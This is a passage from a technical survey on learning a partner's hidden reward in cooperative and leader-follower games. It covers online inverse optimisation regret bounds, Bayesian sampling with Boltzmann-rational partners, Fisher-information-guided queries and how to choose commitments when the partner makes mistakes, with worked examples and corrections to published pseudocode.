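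Additional suboptimal experts can shrink the feasible set, but Poiani and colleagues show that they also make it statistically harder to estimate. A learner may be unable to recover the feasible set from recorded data. For this case, *Reward Compatibility* points to estimating two other sets instead, the largest the learner can find from the data that lies inside the feasible set and the smallest it can find that contains it.

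### Total loss over any number of rounds

A bound on mistakes ignores losses smaller than ε, which can add up indefinitely. Research on online inverse linear optimisation counts every loss. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this setting with a medical resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one an experienced physician chooses. The resident never finds out how good any treatment was. Each option is a vector of d attributes, and the physician picks the option with the highest score under a fixed vector of hidden weights. All of these vectors have length at most 1. In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the options correspond to policies, the attributes to their discounted visits and the weights to the hidden reward.

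For years, the best practical guarantees grew with the number of rounds T. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) traces how the bound on total regret improved from order √T to d⁴ ln T and then d ln T. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization under M-Convex* (2026) gave a bound of order d log d that holds for any number of rounds, but only for option sets with a special combinatorial structure. Dewasurendra then proved a bound of order d for arbitrary sets, using an algorithm that is too slow in practice. Cai and colleagues found a fast algorithm whose total regret never exceeds 20.8d. They report that an AI system called Cogentic produced the main result from an initial prompt, and that they verified the proof themselves.

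Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, reduced the regret bound to order √d, but could not show that his algorithm runs in polynomial time. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, soon achieved polynomial time, with a total regret of at most 12.75√d. For d = 391, that is about 252, compared with about 8,100 under Cai and colleagues' bound.

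No algorithm can guarantee an expected loss of lower order than √d, where d is the number of attributes. If the hidden weights are ±1/√d with random signs, an adversary can offer a choice between +1 and −1 on a new attribute each round. The learner has to guess the sign of that attribute's weight and loses 2/√d when it is wrong, which happens half the time. Over d rounds, the expected loss is √d.

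The fast algorithms use the same inequality as the ellipsoid method, as *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (2021) first did. The difference between the expert's choice and the learner's recommendation shows which way to correct the estimate of the weights, and the learner moves its estimate that way instead of cutting a set in half. It takes long steps in new directions and shorter ones in directions it has already explored. In the algorithm of Cai and colleagues, every shortening is permanent, so each one has to be small. Gupta and colleagues cancel a shortening once the estimate has moved far enough from its position when the shortening began, so they can use larger ones.

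Their bound also limits mistakes in repeated inverse reinforcement learning, although they do not say so. A hidden reward with entries between −1 and 1 has length at most √d, so the total loss is at most 12.75d and the learner makes fewer than 12.75d/ε mistakes. For d = 391 and ε = 0.1, that is about 50,000. This is more than with the centre of gravity but far fewer than the ellipsoid method's 2 million, and the computation remains manageable. The ellipsoid bound is lower for very small ε, below about 0.0015 in this example.

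These algorithms help less in the cooperative game. Cai and colleagues point out that the expert needn't be optimal if its choice is at least as good as the learner's recommendation. An optimal partner meets this condition, because its response is at least as good as the one the learner planned for it. A learner who saw complete responses could therefore use one of these algorithms to choose its guesses, and the total amount by which the partner improved on the learner's plans would be finite, even over infinitely many episodes. But this total is not the regret, since in the two-door game it is zero even if the learner opens the wrong door every time.

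*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) extends the guarantee to experts who make errors. The bound on the learner's total shortfall relative to the expert's actual choices then grows with the square root of the expert's accumulated losses. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, like the normalised rewards in the cooperative game, the part of the bound that remains when the expert makes no errors grows with log(d + 1) instead of √d.

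The table sets these guarantees beside the one for the linear-programming loop.

| Result | Assumptions | What the learner observes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learner sets the tasks | Optimal human; free choice of environment and task reward | Average visits under the optimal policy | Reward of every state to within ε after O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations |
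| *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, somebody else sets the tasks | Optimal human who checks every proposal | Optimal policy for the same task after each mistake | At most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes; every algorithm makes order d log(1/ε) in the worst case |
| *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trajectories | Optimal human who checks every action | One run from the state where the learner erred | Order d²/ε² mistakes, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability |
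| Zhao and colleagues | Optimal follower; shared reward with d parameters | Response and noisy reward | From a single round to order (1/ε)^((d−2)/2) rounds or more, depending on the reward |
| *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, background result | Optimal follower; leader knows its own payoffs | Follower's action | Near-optimal commitment |
| Metelli and colleagues | Unknown transitions; fixed number of steps | Sampled next states and expert actions | Feasible set to accuracy ε with order (H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S) samples, up to logarithmic factors |
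| Gupta and colleagues | Linear score; expert at least as good as the recommendation | Expert's choice from the same options | Total regret of at most 12.75√d over any number of rounds |
| Kleine Büning and colleagues, Proposition 1 | Optimal partner who breaks ties at random; exposure condition | Complete response to the learner's own commitment | Average regret tends to zero, with no useful rate |

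## Learning from a partner who makes mistakes

The linear-programming loop and its guarantee depend on a partner who always responds optimally, and a single mistake can break them. Suppose the room rewards in the three-room game are (3, 1, 2). The learner opens A and B, and the partner enters B by mistake. The learner permanently adds the constraint b ≥ a, which rules out the true reward. In the next two episodes, the partner correctly enters A instead of C and then C instead of B, which adds a ≥ c and c ≥ b. Only rewards with a = b = c satisfy all three constraints, so every guess is now constant. Because the loop discards each constant guess and draws a new objective, it never ends.

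Seeing complete responses makes things worse for a learner that assumes its partner is optimal. An optimal partner randomises only between equally good actions, but a Boltzmann-rational partner takes every action with positive probability. The learner would therefore conclude after one episode that actions A and B are equally good, even if the partner chose A 95% of the time.

Mistakes would be common in Maze-Maker even with a fairly reliable partner. Suppose only the reward of 1 remains and the cart is six moves away. If the cart doesn't slip, the reward is worth 0.53 now, and wasting a step on a locked door reduces this to 0.48. With β = 10, the partner is only about 1.7 times as likely to make the correct move as to waste the step.

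### From constraints to probabilities

Kleine Büning and colleagues replace the constraints with a likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour under each candidate reward. They assume the partner is Boltzmann-rational with an unknown β, so the learner infers r and β together. Any other behavioural model with adjustable parameters could be used in the same way.

In episode i the learner commits to a policy and sees one trajectory, τᵢ. The probability of this trajectory is a product of several factors: the probabilities of the starting state, of each player's actions, of each next state and of the episode's length. Only the partner's action probabilities depend on r and β, so the other factors cancel when the learner compares candidates. For a given r and β, the learner can also multiply the probabilities from different episodes. Bayes' rule then gives

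P(r, β | τ₁, …, τ_t) ∝ P(r) P(β) ∏ᵢ ∏ₕ [ exp(β Q∗ᵢ(s, b; r)) / Σ_b′ exp(β Q∗ᵢ(s, b′; r)) ].

P(r) and P(β) are the learner's prior beliefs about r and β. The index h runs over the steps of episode i, and s and b are the state and the partner's action at each step. Q∗ᵢ is the optimal Q-value in the environment that the i-th commitment induces, assuming r is the true reward. The commitments affect the formula only through these Q-values.

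Partial information is also easier to handle when the partner makes mistakes. With an optimal partner, the learner had to consider every complete response consistent with a trajectory. Here, each observed action contributes one factor to the likelihood, and the learner needs no assumption about what the partner would have done in states it never reached.

The learner must keep the denominator of the action probabilities because it depends on r and β. Kleine Büning and colleagues start from the full probabilities, but the simplified form they print next contains only exp(β × the sum of the Q-values). Taken literally, that form would make the method fail. Normalised rewards are never negative, so the sum of the Q-values grows with every step that has any value, and a higher β would always appear to fit better, however erratically the partner behaved. Their exponential prior on β could not prevent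 this, because the total weight over all values of β would be infinite once the sum exceeded the prior's rate of decay.

The three-room game shows how a mistake affects the likelihood. With the equivalent normalised reward (2/3, 0, 1/3) and β = 0.5, A is worth 6 more than B and 3 more than C from the hall. The partner therefore picks A over B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.95, and A over C, or C over B, with probability 0.82. After the mistake and the two correct choices, the true reward fits the partner's choices exactly as well as (1/3, 2/3, 0), which ranks B first, and the uniform reward fits better than either. If the learner then opens A and B five more times and the partner enters A each time, the true reward fits about 3,900 times as well as (1/3, 2/3, 0) and six times as well as the uniform reward.

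### Sampling with Algorithm 4

The learner cannot calculate this distribution for every reward in a game with hundreds of states. Kleine Büning and colleagues' Algorithm 4 draws samples from it with the Metropolis-Hastings method, a random walk that spends more time at more probable points. The walk moves on a grid of normalised rewards, whose entries are all multiples of a step size δ. The prior over rewards is uniform. In each episode, the learner

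1. plays its commitment and adds the new trajectory to its evidence;
2. proposes a neighbouring reward on the grid, for instance by moving δ of reward from one state to another, and draws a new β from a Gamma distribution that depends on the current one;
3. calculates how probable the proposed pair is, given all trajectories so far;
4. moves to the proposed pair if it is more probable than the current one, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, after correcting for any imbalance in how it makes proposals;
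5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has K samples;
6. averages the sampled rewards and the sampled values of β, and computes its next commitment from the two averages.

The next episode's walk starts from the last sample of the current one. Kleine Büning and colleagues found that small steps on the grid were more efficient and robust than other proposals, such as draws from a Dirichlet distribution.

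Most of the computation is in step 3. For each proposed reward, the learner has to solve the partner's planning problem in every environment it has induced so far. In episode 30 of Maze-Maker, that means up to 30 problems with 392 states for a single proposal.

The printed pseudocode needs two corrections. At the start of an episode, it carries over the last sample's score without multiplying in the probability of the new trajectory. If that trajectory has ten actions, each with a probability of about one half, every new proposal scores about 1,000 times too low relative to the old sample until the walk accepts one. Recalculating the old score fixes this. The pseudocode also corrects for imbalance using the probability of the proposal that led to the current pair, when it should use the probability of proposing the reverse move. This doesn't affect moves between grid points with the same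 number of neighbours, but it distorts the samples of β.

Planning with an average reward avoids one weakness of the linear-programming loop, which kept returning to corners of the feasible set where the best room tied with another. But Algorithm 4 still plays whichever commitment looks best, and never chooses one for the information it would provide. In the two-door game it would still open only one door, so the partner would have no choice to make.

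### Separating the reward from the partner's reliability

A partner who makes many mistakes may be careless, or the mistakes may cost little. The learner cannot tell these explanations apart. Take any reward r and mix it with the uniform reward, keeping a share α of the original. Every Q-value is multiplied by α and shifted by the same constant. If β increases to β/α, the product βQ∗ changes only by a constant, which cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The partner's action probabilities therefore stay the same in every state and under every commitment. In the three-room game, these three partners behave identically:

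| Reward (a, b, c) | β | Picks A over B | Picks A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.667, 0, 0.333) | 0.5 | 95% | 82% |
| (0.5, 0.167, 0.333) | 1 | 95% | 82% |
| (0.35, 0.317, 0.333) | 10 | 95% | 82% |

Despite the ambiguity, the learner finds the same best commitment whichever of these pairs it plans with. The pairs' rewards are equivalent, so they rank all joint play the same way, and each pair predicts the same response to every commitment.

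Averaging the reward and β separately can make the learner overestimate the partner's reliability. If the learner had sampled the first and last rows equally often, the averages would be (0.508, 0.158, 0.333) and β = 5.25. These imply that the partner enters B instead of A less than once in ten million times, when the true rate is about one in 20. The product of the two averages is never too low for such a family of pairs, so the learner never underestimates the partner's reliability. It could avoid the error by averaging the product βr, then planning with that average as the reward and an inverse temperature of 1.

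Behaviour gives no evidence about which reward in such a family is the true one, so the learner's position within the family depends entirely on the prior. In large games, the uniform prior puts most of its weight on high-contrast rewards, those farthest from uniform. With 392 states, at least 98% of the prior weight in each family is on rewards within 1% of the maximum contrast, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its surface. If δ is greater than 1/392, the grid excludes all other rewards, since every reward on it must have at least one entry of zero. The error from separate averaging is therefore small or absent.

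The prior on β also affects how quickly the learner comes to trust the partner. Until the partner does something that would be a mistake under the candidate reward, a higher β always fits better, and only the prior keeps β finite. The right value of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, and the learner searches among rewards that sum to one. The Maze-Maker rewards are 1, 2 and 3, and each is still on the board in four of the eight possible lists, so the entries for all 392 states sum to 24. If β = 10 refers to these unscaled rewards, the matching value for the learner is 24 times larger, or 240.

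Kleine Büning and colleagues do not give the rate of their exponential prior on β. If its mean were 1, β = 240 would start out e²⁴⁰ times less plausible than β = 0, which is random play. Each observed action is one of four possible actions, so it can favour reliable play over random play by a factor of at most four. The learner would need to observe at least 174 actions, or about 17 episodes, before β = 240 became more plausible than random play.

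### Results with an erring partner

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested Algorithm 4 in Maze-Maker and in the random games with 200 states, using a partner with β = 10. The learner did not know β and saw only trajectories. Episodes ended at random as before, but lasted at least two steps. In the comparison condition, the learner also saw a new trajectory in every episode, but always under the first, randomly chosen commitment. The researchers averaged the results over ten runs.

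Regret per episode fell steadily when the learner changed its commitments. Repeating the first commitment also improved the reward estimate, but considerably less. The researchers plot the regret but do not give values in the text.

This is a fairer comparison than the one with an optimal partner, where the baseline received only one response. Here both learners received one trajectory per episode, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. As before, only the interactive learner's regret included its mistakes while learning, which put it at a disadvantage.

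The experiment supports the conclusion that seeing several environments is better than seeing one random environment repeatedly. Kleine Büning and colleagues go further and attribute the advantage to intelligent probing of the partner's responses. But Algorithm 4 doesn't choose commitments for the information they would reveal, and the researchers did not compare it with a learner that played a new random commitment in each episode. The simulated partner also followed exactly the model that the learner assumed, and a partner who errs differently could mislead the learner.

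### What mistakes reveal

When an optimal partner enters A instead of C, this shows only that A is at least as good as C. If the partner sometimes enters C by mistake, the frequency of those mistakes also shows how much better A is, because mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, call this the blessing of bounded rationality.

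The setting is a one-shot game in which a leader commits to a probability distribution over its m actions and a follower with n actions responds. The leader knows its own payoffs and the follower's β, but not the follower's payoffs. As in the cooperative game, the log-odds of two follower actions (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal β times the difference between their expected utilities.

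Earlier experiments with people put β at 7.6 when utilities range from 0 to 1. At that value, if a follower splits 80/20 between two actions, the actions' utilities differ by ln 4 / 7.6, or about 0.18. Other experiments gave values of β from 4 to 16, and over that range the gap implied by the same split falls from about 0.35 to 0.09.

Each complete response gives n − 1 such gaps for the leader's current mixture. If the leader plays m linearly independent mixtures, for example each of its actions once, it can solve for the gaps under each action. So m responses are enough, however many actions the follower has. With optimal followers, known methods may need exponentially many responses in the worst case.

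Noisy responses still leave one ambiguity because, like optimal ones, they never reveal a bonus that depends only on the leader's action. Wu and colleagues can ignore such bonuses because their leader knows its own payoffs.

Mistakes also provide evidence about actions that an optimal follower would never take. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the follower gets 0.9 from its first action and 1 from its second, whatever the leader does. An optimal follower always takes the second, and the leader's best action then earns 1.1. But if the follower takes its first action, the leader loses 99 with that same action and gains 100 with its other one. With β = 7.6, the follower takes its first action 32% of the time. The leader's average payoff is then about −31 for the action that was best against an optimal follower, compared with 32 for the other.

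In the cooperative game, one complete response from a Boltzmann-rational partner can be enough to identify the reward. The log-odds of two partner actions in a state equal βγ times the difference between the average values of the states they lead to. These log-odds give linear equations for β times the state values in the induced environment. If the number of independent equations is one less than the number of states, they determine these scaled values up to an additive constant. The partner's most frequent action in each state is the optimal one, so the learner can subtract the discounted average value of the next state under that action from the current state's value and obtain the reward up to equivalence. A random game with 200 states and four partner actions has 600 equations for 199 unknown differences, which is generally enough. An optimal partner's response can identify the reward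 this precisely only if the partner is exactly indifferent between actions in suitable states.

The three-room game needs two commitments, because each pair of doors gives only one equation. When the learner opens A and B, the partner's 95/5 split gives log-odds of 3. The 82/18 split between A and C gives log-odds of 1.5. C's reward is therefore halfway between A's and B's, whatever β is. The learner can find this out while keeping the best room open throughout. With an optimal partner, it would have to randomise over the doors and search for the point where the partner's choice changed.

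### How many noisy responses

These calculations assume that the learner knows the partner's exact probabilities. In practice, the learner usually sees one action at a time and has to estimate them. To estimate each of the two log-odds in the three-room game with a standard error of about 10% of its value, it would need roughly 250 episodes with A and B open and 300 with A and C open.

A partner reveals little about its reward if it almost never makes mistakes or if it chooses almost at random. With two actions, the learner needs the fewest observations, about 230 for 10% accuracy, when the partner takes the better action about 92% of the time. If the log-odds of the better action are 10, mistakes are so rare that the learner needs about 22,000 observations for the same accuracy. If the log-odds are 0.1, the partner takes the two actions almost equally often, and the learner needs about 40,000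 observations to measure the small difference.

Wu and colleagues prove a bound for games of any size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the leader recovers the follower's utilities with an average error of order ε/β, apart from the irrelevant bonuses, after on the order of

m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²)

single responses. Here ρ is the smallest positive probability with which the follower takes any action in response to the leader's queries. It appears because the logarithm turns a relative error in a probability into an absolute error in utility. An action with probability ρ occurs about once in 1/ρ responses, and the leader has to see it about 1/ε² times to estimate its probability to within a relative error of ε. With ten actions for each player, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, the expression is about 760,000, before any constant factor. For β = 7.6, this corresponds to an average error of about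 0.013.

The PURE method plays only the leader's m unmixed actions and repeats them. In simulated games with ten actions per player, its estimates of the utilities were more accurate than those from 100, 1,000 or 10,000 random mixtures. The leader had fewer responses to each mixture when it used more of them. This is consistent with the benefit of varied commitments in Maze-Maker, because variety helps until the commitments cover all the comparisons that matter. After that, repeating them gives more accurate probability estimates.

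With the number of responses fixed, the error grew almost in proportion to the number of leader actions. Wu and colleagues' bound implies slower growth, roughly with the square root of the number of leader actions, although they see the result as confirming it. The estimates improved more slowly when β was low and varied more between games when it was high. A variant called PURE-Exp changes the leader's strategy whenever the follower's responses concentrate on one action, mixing the original action in equal parts with a random strategy. This helped with more reliable followers, but the results still got worse as β rose further. All the followers were simulated because the researchers could not get access to the existing data on people, which would not have let them choose new queries anyway.

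### Choosing actions by Fisher information

PURE repeats a fixed list of actions. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the leader instead chooses each action based on what it has learned so far. Both players choose from continuous ranges, and the leader knows β and the form of the follower's cost function but not its parameters. After every round, the leader estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed responses most probable.

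It then looks for the action with the most Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the probabilities of the follower's responses depend on the unknown parameters. With several parameters, Fisher information is a matrix, and Chen and colleagues consider three ways to turn it into a single score. The leader can maximise

- the trace, which adds up the information about the individual parameters;
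- the determinant, which reduces the volume of the region where the parameters probably lie;
- the smallest eigenvalue, which reduces the uncertainty in the direction the leader knows least about.

In the three-room game, the information about the difference between two rooms' rewards is (9β)² p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the partner picks the better room. With β = 0.5, this is 0.9 for A and B but 3.0 for A and C and for B and C, so choices between rooms with closer rewards are more informative. The determinant and the smallest eigenvalue are zero for every pair, because one pair of doors compares only two rooms. The trace is the same for the two closer pairs, so a learner that maximised it and always broke the tie the same way would open the same pair forever and never learn about the third room.

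Chen and colleagues rule out such games by assuming that every leader action distinguishes the true parameters from all others. Under their assumptions, the estimates converge to the true parameters whatever the leader plays, and choosing actions well only speeds this up. Games like the three-room game would need a rule that accounts for the information already collected, as the method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does.

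Informative actions may also be expensive. In a second algorithm, the leader therefore minimises

estimated cost − ρ_t × information score,

where the weight ρ_t (unrelated to the probability ρ in Wu and colleagues' bound) shrinks to zero over time. In the simulations, the weight falls in proportion to 1/t and drops almost to zero as soon as two successive estimates are close together. Applied to the three-room game with the trace as its score, the rule would prefer A and C to B and C, because they are equally informative and A is the best room.

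The simulations use quadratic costs with three unknown parameters and β = 1, and they show that gaining information conflicts with keeping costs low. The follower's average response is proportional to the leader's action, while the random spread around it stays the same. An action ten times as large therefore makes the parameters much easier to estimate, but it also multiplies the action-dependent part of the leader's expected cost by 100.

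Chen and colleagues first compared purely informative actions with random ones in 50 runs of 20 rounds. The informative actions produced less variable estimates under all three scores. They then ran the second algorithm, using the smallest eigenvalue, for 300 runs of 100 rounds, and compared it with a leader that always minimised its estimated cost. After 20 rounds, the exploring leader's estimates varied significantly less. Its actions were also closer to the best commitment in the early rounds, in both the median and the best run. Later the two leaders performed about equally well, as expected once the weight on information is close to zero.

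The researchers plot these gains but do not state their size. They measured how far the leader's action was from the best one, not the cost it accumulated along the way. The simulations therefore show that exploring helps the leader find a good commitment sooner, but not whether the leader recovers the cost of exploring.

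## From an inferred reward to a commitment

Once the learner has estimated the reward, it must decide how to play. This is straightforward if the partner is optimal. The linear-programming loop plans as if the learner controlled both players, and the learner then commits to its own half of the plan. Lemma 2 of Kleine Büning and colleagues proves that no other commitment does better.

Let (π₁, π₂) be an optimal joint policy, and suppose the learner commits to π₁. The partner could play π₂, so its best response achieves at least the value of the joint policy from every state. It cannot achieve more, because no pair of policies has a higher value than an optimal pair. Any other commitment and the partner's response to it also form a pair of policies, so they cannot exceed the joint optimum either.

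The learner therefore only has to solve one ordinary decision problem, in which each action is a pair of learner and partner actions. As in any such problem, one deterministic policy is best from every state, so the learner does not need to randomise or remember past steps. It also does not matter which optimal response the partner picks.

### Commitments when the players' rewards differ

In most leader-follower games the players have different rewards, and none of these simplifications holds. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, begin with a one-shot game. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and the leader's payoff comes first:

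| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move simultaneously, the leader plays Up, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower then plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to choosing between Up and Down with a fair coin, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right. A follower who breaks the tie in the leader's favour plays Right, and the leader gets 2.5 on average.

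In one-shot games, linear programming finds the best mixture in polynomial time. Letchford and colleagues show that the problem is usually NP-hard in games with several states, which means that no polynomial-time method is known. This is true when the leader's actions can depend only on the present state or a fixed number of past steps, and also when the leader remembers everything but cannot signal its coming actions to the follower. If the leader has unlimited memory and can send these signals, an algorithm can approximate the best commitment in polynomial time.

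One of their proofs turns the knapsack problem, the task of choosing the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays below a limit, into a game. Chance draws one of the items. The follower can then give the leader the item's value, losing an amount equal to the item's weight. If it refuses, the leader decides whether it loses that amount anyway. The follower hands over the value only if the leader has committed to this punishment for that item. Before the draw, the follower can also leave the game and take a fixed loss. If the threatened items weigh too much in total, it leaves and the leader gets nothing. The leader therefore has to solve the knapsack problem to find its best set of threats.

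Restricting the game can make the problem easier. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (2021) cites a polynomial-time method for games in which no two sequences of play lead to the same state. If sequences can merge but play never returns to an earlier state, the problem is still easy for leaders who may not randomise, but NP-hard for those who may. For general discounted games with several states, *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012) gives a finite method that requires much more computation, a non-linear program in which some variables must be integers.

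In the cooperative game, an optimal partner already wants what the learner wants, so threats have no use. They become useful when the partner makes mistakes.

### A worse branch can be the better commitment

Suppose the partner chooses between a sure reward of 3 and a branch in which the learner alone decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. There is no discounting, and the partner is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

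If the learner commits to 1, the partner takes the sure reward with probability e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88, and the expected reward is 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1 = 2.76. If the learner commits to 0, that probability rises to e³/(e³ + e⁰) = 0.95, and the expected reward is 0.95 × 3, or 2.86. The learner gives up a reward of 1 in the 5% of episodes where the partner still enters the branch, but the partner makes that mistake less than half as often.

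But once play has reached the branch, 1 is better than 0, so no commitment is best from both states. A commitment is called dominating if it is at least as good as every other from every state. Lemma 2 guarantees that one exists if the partner is optimal. Theorem 3 of Kleine Büning and colleagues shows that this guarantee fails for any partner whose action probabilities are proportional to a strictly increasing function of the Q-values. Their proof uses this game with a sure reward x and a branch worth y or 0. For every y above zero, a large enough x produces the conflict. With β = 1 and y = 1, this happens when x exceeds about 1.83.

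The best commitment also depends on how reliable the partner is:

| β | Value of committing to 1 | Value of committing to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.46 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 2.76 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 2.96 | 2.99 |

A partner who plays at random enters the branch half the time whatever the learner does, so the learner should make the branch as good as possible. When β is about 0.52 or higher, the learner does better by discouraging the partner from entering the branch than by making that mistake less harmful. As β grows further, the partner almost never enters the branch, and the difference between the two strategies disappears.

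No commitment is best from every starting point, so the benchmark for regret depends on where episodes start. If more than about 9% of episodes began in the branch, committing to 1 would be better on average even with β = 1. The commitment also works only if the learner cannot revise its policy later. If it could, it would switch to 1 once the partner had entered the branch, and a partner who foresaw this would be as tempted to enter as before.

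A partner who errs at a fixed rate causes the same problem for a different reason. An ε-greedy partner plays its best response with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. With two actions and ε = 0.2, it picks the wrong one 10% of the time. Suppose the partner can take a sure reward of 1 or let the learner choose between two options. The risky option gives 2 if the partner then moves correctly and −17 if it doesn't. The safe option gives 0 either way.

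The risky option is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 17 = 0.1, so it is better than the safe one within the branch. But the partner plans as if it will make no further mistakes, so it values the risky branch at 2 and usually goes there. Measured from the start of the game, committing to the risky option is worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, while committing to the safe option is worth 0.9. Kleine Büning and colleagues use a game of this form to prove Lemma 3, the counterpart of Theorem 3 for ε-greedy partners.

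### Planning with two value functions

Without a dominating commitment, the learner cannot rely on value iteration, a standard planning method for decision processes. Value iteration repeatedly picks the best action in each state using the current values of the states that may follow. This works only if choosing what is best in a later state never makes an earlier state worse. In Chen and colleagues' games, a round consists of one leader action and one response, so a leader who knows the costs and β can optimise its action directly. With several states, the computation can be intractable. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) proves that finding the best commitment against a Boltzmann-type follower is NP-hard in sequential games with hidden information, even if the players' interests are exactly opposed. The cooperative game has no hidden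 states, so this proof does not establish how hard it is to solve.

Kleine Büning and colleagues use an approximation, their Algorithm 2, which proceeds as if a dominating commitment existed. It keeps two values for every state. V is the value the players will actually achieve, given the partner's mistakes. V̂ is the value the partner expects, which leaves out its own future mistakes. For each state, the algorithm

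1. uses V̂ to calculate how good each partner action b looks to the partner under each learner action a, Q̂(s, a, b) = r(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V̂(s′);
2. converts these numbers into the partner's action probabilities, which are proportional to exp(β Q̂(s, a, b));
3. picks the learner action with the highest expected V in the next state, given those probabilities;
4. updates V(s) with the partner's probabilities, and V̂(s) with the partner's best action.

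It repeats these steps for all states until V stops changing.

In the three-room game, with the normalised reward (2/3, 0, 1/3) and β = 0.5, room A is worth 6 from the hall, C is worth 3 and B is worth nothing. An optimal partner would enter A whenever its door was open, so joint planning rates opening A and B the same as opening A and C. With A and B open, the actual partner enters B by mistake 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.28. With A and C open, it enters C by mistake 18% of the time, for an average loss of 0.55. Algorithm 2 therefore opens A and B. If β were below about 0.29, mistakes would be so common that the algorithm would open A and C instead.

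The algorithm handles this case correctly because the learner's choice and the partner's mistake happen in the same state. It fails when the learner has to make a later state worse to prevent the partner's earlier mistake. In the game with the sure reward of 3, it compares 1 and 0 within the branch, picks 1, and ends up with 2.76 instead of 2.86. A learner that compared complete commitments from the starting state would avoid the error, but Maze-Maker has far too many commitments to compare.

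Algorithm 2 is exact at both extremes of β, apart from ties. When β = 0, the partner's behaviour does not depend on the commitment, so the learner faces an ordinary single-player problem. As β goes to infinity, V and V̂ coincide and the method becomes joint planning. Algorithm 3 applies the same idea to ε-greedy partners. It computes the partner's choices from the original transitions and the learner's values from transitions that include the random actions. In the example with the risky option, it also picks the option that looks better within the branch, and gets 0.19 instead of 0.9.

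Kleine Büning and colleagues compared both algorithms with joint planning in Maze-Maker and in random games. Algorithm 2 achieved higher returns than joint planning throughout, with the largest advantage at low β and almost none at β = 20. Algorithm 3 also outperformed joint planning whenever the partner made mistakes, and at ε = 0 both played an optimal commitment. The researchers plot the returns but do not give the numbers. They also do not compare the algorithms with the best possible commitment, so the experiments show that allowing for mistakes helps, but not how much value the approximation still loses.

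### Several rewards still feasible

Lemma 2 and Algorithm 2 take a single reward as given, but the learner usually has to act while several rewards are still possible. It can plan for one estimate, plan for the average of the possible rewards, or minimize its largest possible regret. These rules can lead to different commitments even in a tiny game.

This example adds a room M between L and R to the two-door game, in which the linear-programming loop kept opening the wrong door. One of the three rooms gives a reward of 1 on entry. The learner may open any number of doors, but each door beyond the first delays entry by one step. With γ = 0.9, the reward is worth 1 if only its door is open, 0.9 if one other door is also open and 0.81 if all three are open. The partner knows where the reward is and responds optimally. The learner assigns a probability of 0.6 to the reward being in L, 0.35 to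 M and 0.05 to R.

| Rule | Doors opened | Expected regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the most probable reward | L | 0.40 | 1 |
| Plan for the average reward | L | 0.40 | 1 |
| Maximise the average value | L and M | 0.145 | 1 |
| Minimise the largest regret | L, M and R | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The average reward and the average value give different answers because the partner knows more than the learner. The average reward is 0.6 for L, 0.35 for M and 0.05 for R. If the learner plans with these numbers, it assumes the partner would also act on them and always enter L. Opening L and M then appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, less than the 0.6 for opening L alone. In fact, the partner would enter M whenever the reward was there, so opening both doors is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

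Algorithm 1 plans for one feasible reward, and Algorithm 4 passes its averages to Algorithm 2. Neither takes into account that the partner can use what it knows, so both undervalue commitments that leave the partner a choice.

Minimising the largest regret requires no probabilities, which suits a learner that has only a feasible set. But it gives an improbable reward the same weight as a likely one. In the example, the learner accepts a guaranteed loss of 0.19 to guard against a reward in R that it considers very unlikely. A learner that maximised the average value would also open all three doors if the probability of R were above 10%. These figures cover a single episode and leave out what the learner would gain later from seeing the partner's choice.

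The better rules are harder to compute. Suppose the partner first walks down one of k corridors, and the learner has committed to opening one of the n rooms at the end of each. Every feasible reward makes some of the rooms good and the others worthless. The partner knows which rooms are good, so it picks a corridor where the learner will open a good one, if such a corridor exists. If the feasible rewards are equally likely, the learner maximises the average value by choosing k rooms that include a good one for as many rewards as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. Minimising the largest regret is also NP-hard, because it requires deciding whether k rooms can include a good one for every reward. The polynomial-time shortcut of Lemma 2 therefore works only when the learner plans for a single reward.

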